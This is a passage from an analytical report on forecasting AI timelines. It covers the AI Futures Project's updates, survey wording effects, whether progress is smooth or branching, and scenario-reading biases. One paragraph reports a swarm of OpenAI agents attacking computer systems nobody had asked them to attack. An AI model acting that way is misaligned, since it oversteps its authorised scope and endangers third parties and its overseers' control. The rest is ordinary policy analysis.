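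Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought Automated Coder required, at 80% success, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

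By August the group had lost some faith in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's values are 2, 20 and 5 months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But nobody knows today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest believable figure, and Anthropic staff put theirs at 4 in an internal survey. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

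Kokotajlo was struck that separate extrapolations of uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the settings for all three. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have been biased anyway.

### A year that is a goal

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. Someone who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that the group had pushed its prediction back by 13 years.

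The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, corrects a related problem. It acknowledges that the forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters assumed the opposite. The update says that every forecast from then on assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. GO-Science's scenarios have a similar condition, since they leave out new government policy. The condition matters to the ministry because any law it helps pass to slow AI would make the real date later than the published one.

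### What a dated story commits its authors to

Given this confusion, the group could have published only the curve. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one motive for including the story was a lack of good scenarios that followed events all the way through. The group's stronger argument is that making concrete predictions and asking others to state their disagreements lets people check later who was right.

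They had some reason for confidence, because in 2021 Kokotajlo had published a year-by-year story running to 2026 that anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports to China. But Alexander notes that the export limits came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the story predicted, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not appear.

A dated story also lets readers check a forecast early. A 50% chance of AGI by 2030 gives them almost nothing to check in 2026, whereas *AI 2027* made claims about 2025. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to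 75% in July, and by August they put it at 70–90%.

Some of the story's other claims were more accurate than its numbers, and others were less accurate. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the authors see no sign of that. The predictions about how much the public would notice AI were the furthest off.

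The 65% figure calls for some caution because the authors graded their own predictions and the result depends on how they averaged them. Counting each prediction separately, instead of by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The August grading also dropped some older predictions. A pace of 75% assumes that the world is following the scenario's path more slowly, which is a generous assumption when there is no sign of the scenario's Chinese merger.

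Readers also can't tell from the story how likely it is. Alexander has given odds for parts of it, but not for the whole. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten readers, he puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, meaning AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI then needs less than a year to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The plot of *AI 2027* needs roughly both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. They probably aren't, since early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the AI Futures Model, but the chance of both can't exceed 25%. Each further event in the plot makes the whole story less likely, even though added detail tends to make a story more convincing.

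### The same experts, asked another way

Surveys seem to avoid these problems because they ask many researchers for numbers and publish the median. The largest recent one is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), which reports answers that AI researchers gave in 2023. One version of its question about when AI will arrive gave a year and asked for the probability that AI arrives by then, while the other gave a probability and asked for the year.

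People don't have a settled probability in mind for AI arriving by each future year, so their forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a researcher is asked in 2023 how long it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 50%. The researcher says 20 years, which gives a median of 2043. Asked instead for the chance of arrival within 20 years, the same researcher says 35%. If the chance is the same every year, that answer implies a median of 32 years, or 2055. The second wording may make the researcher consider whether AI will arrive at all, while the first assumes it will and asks only when.

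*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, estimates that differences in question wording shift survey forecasts by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the actual change in researchers' forecasts between two surveys a year apart, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A planner who compared two surveys with differently worded questions could therefore see a 13-year change when opinion hadn't moved.

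The definition of the milestone changes the forecast much more. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. Its median for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy AI. But the AI Futures Project describes the milestone as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which does not require deployment. If machines outperform people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. Some of the gap probably reflects the wording.

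### Short, medium and long

The table lists current forecasts and what each one is about. The two dates marked "about" are the group's January medians, adjusted by the year-and-a-half shift it reported in April.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 |
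| Halstead, August 2026 | The same | Before 2030 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | About mid-2033 |
| Forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI, as the sites define it | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
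| AI researchers, 2023 survey | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

Leaders of the big AI companies give some of the earliest forecasts. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

In conversation, people usually reduce such forecasts to "short", "medium" or "long" timelines. These terms have no agreed boundaries, so suppose that short means before 2030, medium means the 2030s and long means 2040 or later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from the end of 2029 in August 2025 to "around 2030" that November, so a shift of about half a year changed his label from short to medium. Lifland's median moved ten years, from 2060 to 2050, between 2021 and 2022, but his label stayed long. The survey's 2047 and 2116 are also both long, although many of today's officials could still be working in 2047 and none will be in 2116.

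The label also omits the spread of each forecast. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, gives Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That timeline counts as short, but it leaves a 40% chance that the ministry's 2030 testing centre opens before there is an Automated Coder to test. Lifland's December 2025 forecast, with a median in 2032, counts as medium, but it included a 10% chance that AI would take over a company's programming by mid-2027, before the ministry could have finished hiring.

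## Does AI progress follow smooth trends, or does it branch?

The objection to named branches assumes that they are points on a continuum. The ministry's three scenarios for 2030 (Plateau, Steady Climb and Take-off) would then be three values of one number that could also fall anywhere in between. If that assumption is wrong, separate scenarios may be accurate.

The future could fail to be smooth in several ways. In a jump, a quantity changes suddenly, as when a model fails a task every time in March and its successor solves it every time in April. In a bend, the growth rate changes but the quantity still passes through every intermediate value, as when a time horizon doubles every seven months and then every four. In a fork, two histories that were nearly identical up to some moment diverge, perhaps because a parliament passes a law by one vote in one history and rejects it in the other.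 A planner can cover bends with a wide enough range, but forks are a good reason to write separate scenarios.

### Steady inputs

The best evidence for smooth trends comes from compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of effective compute into three factors. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have increased effective compute by a further factor of about three each year. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten.

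Unlike the other two factors, spending consists of decisions. If investors held spending constant, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, but after five years it would be about 98 times (2.5⁵) lower than the trend implies. The decisions of a few boards of directors would have bent the curve without causing a jump.

The usual way to predict AI ability from inputs is with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to experiments to estimate how a model improves with more compute. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down. Scaling laws alone can't tell us how fast AI becomes more useful. If every further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, then tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially.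 Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which the original scaling laws don't describe.

Long smooth trends have misled people before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction in the 1900s to predict that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's more careful version, each technology follows an S-curve (fast growth, then a plateau) and a steeper curve takes over from the last one, so overall progress looks smooth only over long periods. A four-year planning window could fall on a plateau or a steep stretch, and either would be consistent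 with Kurzweil's account.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement over AI's trajectory is more a philosophical argument about technological change than a technical one. That goes too far for compute, which people can measure. But no measurement can show in advance that the next S-curve will start soon enough to continue the trend.

### Scores that seem to jump

Around 2022, researchers began reporting emergent abilities, skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly right answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic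 of OpenAI's GPT-3 models with partial credit, the models improved steadily instead of suddenly.

Suppose a task has several steps, each with the same chance of success, and a model must get all of them right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of passing a 5-step task | Chance of passing a 20-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% |

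A tester who looked only at the last column would see the model go from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding, while the first column shows a model that was already fairly good getting better.

Later work found that some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stay at the level of random guessing until their error at predicting text falls below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. The error itself falls smoothly towards that value. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*: a model learns many small skills one at a time, each abruptly, and the average looks smooth because there are so many. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024)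 trained small models specifically on a task and could sometimes predict from them whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. A threshold is much less of a problem for the ministry if testers can predict it.

The most dramatic recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

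All-or-nothing scoring could explain why the rise looked like a jump, but not why it took only eight months. If the test behaved like the 20-step task, going from 1% to 70% would mean that the chance of an error at each step fell from about 21% to under 2%, a twelvefold drop, or a halving about every ten weeks. If the errors halved steadily, the score would have gone from 1% in March to 11% in mid-May, 35% in late July and 59% in early October, so anyone who ran the test every two months would have seen several smaller gains instead of a jump. Progress would still have been extremely fast. An official who read in March that AI scored under 1% and planned for several years of human advantage would have been badly wrong, whether or not the foundation gave partial credit.

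### Has the growth rate changed?

Averages over many tests avoid most of the scoring problem. Google DeepMind keeps an internal index built on 92 tests, and in October 2026 it published the index's recent growth in a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to a Russian technology site's account, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute. It reported no significant speed-up in its AI research from using AI.

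An index like this would look smooth even if the score on every test in it jumped. If 92 tests each switched from fail to pass on a random date over five years, one or two would switch each month and the average would rise almost in a straight line. So the index is good evidence about the overall pace but weak evidence about any single skill, such as breaking into computer networks, which may be the one the ministry's testers care about.

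The lack of a statistically significant change is also weaker evidence of a steady pace than it sounds. The measured growth rate rose by 30%, and "not significant" means only that noise could have produced such a rise by chance. If the increase is real and lasts, the next four years will bring more than five years of progress at the old pace.

People inside the companies describe a larger change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November that this kind of self-improvement was behind his company's recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). About six weeks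 earlier, the company had reported no significant speed-up.

Both accounts may be partly right. AI could be speeding up research enough for engineers to notice daily, but not yet enough to distinguish from chance in a noisy index. DeepMind's figures on automation are mixed. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, and the share of code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but the other 88% still needed human work. The report's conclusion also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff. Amodei and Kavukcuoglu run companies whose value depends on people believing in rapid progress. METR's outside estimate that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year is better evidence for a bend in the trend, at least at one company.

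### A smooth equation with two outcomes

If AI speeds up AI research, a smooth trend can contain something very like a fork. Let *S* be effective compute relative to today, so that *S* = 1 now, and suppose that it feeds back on its own growth:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *S*^*r*

The left side is the speed at which *S* grows. The constant *a* sets the growth rate today, and *r* measures the strength of the feedback. If *r* is exactly 1, *S* grows by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage shrinks as *S* rises. Above 1, it grows as *S* rises, and the equation reaches infinity after 1/((*r* − 1) × *a*) years. With *a* = 2.3, which makes *S* grow tenfold a year at *r* = 1, the results are:

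| *r* | After one year | After two years | After four years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 8× | 44× | 680× | The growth rate falls towards zero |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 10,000× | Tenfold a year for ever |
| 1.1 | 14× | 480× | 110 billion× | Infinite after 4.3 years |

The equation's output changes continuously with *r*. If *r* rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the value after two years passes through every number between 44 and 480. But *r* = 1 still separates two kinds of future. When *r* is below 1, growth slows by itself, and when *r* is above 1, growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it. The OECD's rules for the time horizon fall on both sides of this threshold. Doublings that take 30% longer each time correspond to *r* = 0.62, and doublings that take 10% less time each time correspond to *r* = 1.15.

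While people do the research, a rise in *S* adds no researchers, so the feedback is weak and *r* is low. As AI takes over more of the work, each rise in *S* also adds research labour, which strengthens the feedback. Two things weaken it: good ideas get harder to find, and experiments need chips that better algorithms can't supply. *r* could therefore rise gradually, either past 1 or to some level below it, without anyone noticing when the change happened.

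An *r* slightly above the threshold doesn't matter much for a 2030 plan. At *r* = 1.01, the equation takes 43 years to reach infinity, and for the first few years the curve is almost the same as at 0.99. The ministry needs to know whether *r* is well above 1.

Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would slow growth long before the curve reached infinity, making it S-shaped. They say nobody knows where the frictions would start for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. For illustration, suppose that *S* can never exceed a trillion times its present value, and that a forecaster's belief about *r* is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

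| Effective compute in five years, relative to today | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000× | 9% |
| 1,000× to 1 million× | 52% |
| 1 million× to 1 billion× | 13% |
| 1 billion× to 1 trillion× | 4% |
| At the limit | 22% |

The forecaster started with a smooth, single-peaked distribution and ended with two separate clusters. Almost nothing lies just below the limit, because any curve that gets that high is growing so fast that it reaches the limit within weeks or months. A reader who saw only the median, 100,000×, would not know about the cluster at the top. Genewein and colleagues warn more generally that, with exponential or hyperbolic growth, the mean or median may not be very informative for decision makers.

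This is the strongest technical argument for treating take-off as a separate scenario, but it depends on the belief about *r*. If the standard deviation is 0.03 instead of 0.1, the chance of reaching the limit within five years falls to about half a per cent, and a single range describes the forecast quite well.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether they saw a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research. Most of those at the leading AI companies did. Academics were more divided, and several saw large obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One researcher called the alternative to a continuous path a "quantum leap".

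Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar route, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what happens after that. Participant 1, who works at a leading AI company, believed in a "bootstrapping level", a set of thresholds that a model must pass before it can improve without people, such as being able to judge and rank its own answers. Participant 1 argued that once a model can do this, human time stops limiting progress.

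Participant 6, also at a leading company, thought it was a mistake to think in terms of a threshold. Other people talked as if self-improvement didn't exist today and somebody would one day get it working, but to Participant 6 it seemed "much more gradual", more like an increase in the supply of labour. The two views are partly compatible, because in the equation above the supply of AI labour rises gradually, but the long-run outcome still depends on which side of a threshold it ends up on. The main disagreement is about whether people could tell at the time that the threshold had been passed.

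Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen transcripts. In eleven, they mentioned limits on compute, which is an argument for a low *r*. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. Participant 13, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, so opinions did not divide exactly between companies and universities.

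These interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal networks and referrals. They used the AI model Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026. According to the same Russian account of DeepMind's index, specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI for an October 2026 report that they expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it.

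The interviewees also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or companies. Participant 24, who works on forecasting, said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. Even if research automation is gradual, a legislator has to choose a point at which the law applies, and that point will look arbitrary. Amodei makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He writes that people treat it as a yes-or-no matter when it is "a broad spectrum of activities", and that the task is to draw a principled line along it.

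### Events that happen or don't

Some of the things that shape AI are discrete. US limits on chip exports to China took effect on a specific date in late 2022. In September 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, and Congress will either pass it or not. A war that closed the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips would break the compute trend within months, and forecasters could not predict it by extending that trend.

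The dates are discrete, but the effects usually vary by degree. If export controls slow a country's compute growth from fourfold to threefold a year, the country will have 75% of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and 24% after five. Slightly leakier controls would leave it with slightly more. A planner can therefore write one scenario with controls and one without, but each still needs a range of outcomes. The effects of the access law that the ministry cares about would also vary by degree, depending on how many companies it covers and how many days before release testers get access.

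Accidents are also discrete, and their effects can extend well beyond the direct damage. Amodei says he came to support slowing AI down because progress had sped up and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Without the incident, the trend in capability would have been the same, but one of the most influential people in the industry might have acted later.

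### Branching sociotechnical pathways

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, generalizes from reactions like this one. Jedlička argues that plausible AI futures should be modelled as "branching sociotechnical pathways", because societies' responses to a technology change its course.

The paper identifies several mechanisms. People act on their interpretation of a situation, right or wrong. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. People also organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811–12, and others organise against them. Early choices can become locked in. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Countries with different institutions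 adopt the same technology at different speeds. Finally, some people grow attached to AI companions and carers, while others resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom. Jedlička imagines the two groups hardening into political blocs.

A "social singularity" is a break in social life that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. It could happen before the technology arrives, and could speed up, slow or stop AI development. Forecasters who extend a trend leave this out, because the trend comes from a period when most people weren't trying very hard to stop AI.

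Jedlička, however, criticizes two accounts in which people gradually lose influence to AI with little resistance. The paper doesn't test trends in compute or capability, or show that they branch. Many of the mechanisms it describes are also matters of degree, such as the share of people who trust AI companions and the speed at which countries adopt AI. A fork would require something more, such as a protest movement that grows by itself once it is large enough. Jedlička cites research on such tipping points but doesn't estimate where one might lie for AI.

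The paper is also of limited use to planners. Jedlička concedes that it contains no systematic procedure for turning the mechanisms into scenarios, that its historical analogies are mainly heuristic, and that the timing could be years or decades. A revolt might redirect AI, or governments might suppress the revolt and entrench the existing course. Because the paper allows for either outcome at any time, its account is hard to prove wrong. The paper is probably most useful as a checklist. The ministry's team could ask what unions, voters and rival governments do in Plateau, Steady Climb and Take-off, which the three scenarios currently leave out.

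### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model is a small test of whether such reactions redirect AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The company acted on what it expected, as in Jedlička's theory, rather than in response to an incident, and the choice was clearly discrete.

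Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's modelling the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Most of the progress went ahead because Anthropic's other research continued during those weeks.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a delay of two or three days lowers it by about 1.5%. Even if all six weeks had carried through, the horizon would be about 21% lower, which is too small a difference to see on the trend chart because METR's measurement error is a factor of two or more.

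The group's model computes progress smoothly from compute and research labour, so the estimated effect of a short interruption to one input was bound to be small. The estimate covers only the delay itself, but a commenter under StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety work. It also leaves out the example that the delay sets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices at one company put pressure on the others to match them. If the delay helped to bring about a law that slowed the whole industry, most of its effect would come through that law. Nobody can yet say whether the delay will do so, and Lifland's group wants much more than this, namely a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement.

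The group's other estimates show how far the size of a decision matters:

| Decision | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimate assumes that the company keeps it up throughout a take-off. Amodei proposes the longer wait as a legal requirement, and the modelling generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland stresses that both sets of figures are medians of very wide distributions. An agreement that held AI back for many years would clearly be a fork. But there is no natural boundary between a delay of a few days and one of many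 years, so planners can't tell whether a decision deserves its own scenario just from the fact that somebody made it.

### Which parts are continuous

| | Examples | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | Effective compute, averages over many tests, the time horizon, the share of firms that let agents act alone, the length of a delay | Each can take intermediate values, though its growth rate can change |
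| Discrete | A law passing, an embargo or war starting, an accident, a company's decision to train or release a model | Each happens or doesn't, on a date, and its effect can still be large or small |
| Disputed | Whether single skills appear suddenly | Scoring explains many jumps, but some thresholds remain under continuous scoring |
| Disputed | Whether the growth rate rose in 2026 | Company leaders say it did, and DeepMind's index shows a rise too small to tell from noise |
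| Disputed | Whether AI's feedback on its own research is well above the threshold | Nobody has measured it, and researchers disagree |
| Disputed | Whether public reaction will redirect AI | History has examples both ways, and the timing is unknown |

The premise holds up best for Plateau and Steady Climb, which differ only in growth rate, and the rate could take any value between theirs. Take-off is easier to justify as a separate scenario, because strong feedback would leave few possible outcomes between it and Steady Climb. The law on access is the clearest branch point the ministry faces, but it arises in all three scenarios and so doesn't distinguish them.

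## What do experiments show about how people read scenarios and ranges?

Even if Take-off deserves its own scenario, an official may misjudge its chances after reading the story. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people judge stories and ranges, mostly with students and on subjects such as floods, oil prices and demand for mobile phones. None of the experiments below gave officials AI forecasts in different formats, so the experiments' value to the ministry depends on how closely each task resembles officials' work.

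### An added cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

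A Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both events contains a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They think people naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded Poland. That chance is fairly high, and it unintentionally raises their estimate for the two events together.

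The effect varied in size. On average, 245 Canadian students gave a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America a 2.2% chance, and 3.1% when a Californian earthquake caused the flood. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and 0.36% when the question added a sharp rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil effect was smaller than the Polish one because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil use thinks of prices anyway. In other problems, they found that adding a cause tends to raise the estimate when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself, and wouldn't otherwise have occurred to the reader.

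The clinic scandal in the ministry's Showroom story probably meets all three conditions. Few officials asked about strong models that hardly any firm uses would think of insurers. A Take-off story in which AI builds better AI should gain less from its cause, because heads of AI companies now discuss that cause in interviews.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, just as an official usually reads one report with nothing to compare it with. But many people make the same error even when they can compare the two statements. When 115 students saw both statements about a randomly chosen man, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age referred to a second, unrelated man, 29% of 90 students made the error. So about half of the error depended on the link between age and heart attacks.

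Some researchers think the wording of the question causes much of the trouble. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make many such biases disappear. Frequencies are awkward for a future that will happen only once, but they would suit a simulation-based forecast. The AI Futures Project, for example, could report how many of 100 runs reach Automated Coder by 2030.

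Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination and to show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because a chain of likely steps feels more probable than it is. A story with seven steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has a 48% chance of happening. *AI 2027* has many more steps. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about the Istanbul result, suggests counting the details that a favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

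### Listing the cases raises the total

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) describes a related effect that occurs even without a story. People give a higher probability to "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to "a natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this unpacking. Participants might take the list as a hint that the researcher thinks those causes are important. To remove that hint, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of their own phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

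Splitting the alternatives to an outcome into separate possibilities lowers the probability people assign to that outcome. The 2026 UK set has four detailed stories about slow or continued progress and one about take-off, so an official who judges the chance of take-off after reading all five should give a lower figure than one who read only the Take-Off story.

*Support Theory* predicts that people's separate probability estimates for two exclusive cases, such as "take-off" and "no take-off", add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, so even a two-way split doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities.

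The closest test on experts comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made 82,361 forecasts for the project (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock put some of them through a scenario exercise on whether Canada would break up. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities added up to 1.0 on the simple question, but the total rose to an average of 1.58 when they put a probability on each combination of separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

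Tetlock divides his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the probabilities they gave in the scenario exercise added up to 2.09 on average, when they should have totalled 1. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, and that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Hedgehogs were protected because they scoffed at the odd hypotheticals.

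Scaling the probabilities back to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins with a 15% chance that AI progress stalls, 70% that it continues and 15% that it takes off. After an afternoon of vivid stories about stalls and take-offs, the expert says 39%, 79% and 40%, which add up to 158%. Dividing by 1.58 gives 25%, 50% and 25%. The total is now correct, but stall and take-off have each gained ten points only because someone described them in detail. Collins reports that after this kind of correction, the foxes' accuracy had dropped to the level of the hedgehogs.

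The evidence for a loss of accuracy comes from two topics, Canada and the Japanese economy. Quebec voted against independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so it wasn't unreasonable to raise the probability of a break-up. The probabilities that added up to more than 100% were a mistake regardless of what happened in Quebec.

The result applies well to a workshop where experts estimate the odds of named AI futures one at a time. It applies less directly to GO-Science's workshops, where participants aren't asked for odds. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, which discusses policymakers' use of fictional scenarios about AI, says that moving from probabilities to possibilities avoids some errors of judgement but is still subject to many biases. Officials who estimate the odds themselves will still have the stories in mind.

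Tschoegl and Armstrong defend extreme stories. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting Japan's economy for a Swiss bank's clients, and noticed that fund managers listened to a few forecasters with strong, opposed views to learn how wide the possibilities were. The managers wanted these forecasters to believe their own forecasts. In Tschoegl's experience, clients ignore a forecaster who calls an outcome unlikely but worth thinking about. This is a problem for official scenario sets, whose makers say something very similar about every story in them.

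Training may help. In a later forecasting project, some participants spent less than an hour a year learning to reason with probabilities, and others spent the same time learning to develop scenarios. The scenario training covered best and worst cases and the forces behind them, but it also taught people that the probabilities of the options must add up to 100%. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves decisions, and this programme is a rare exception.

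### Readers make two piles out of a scale

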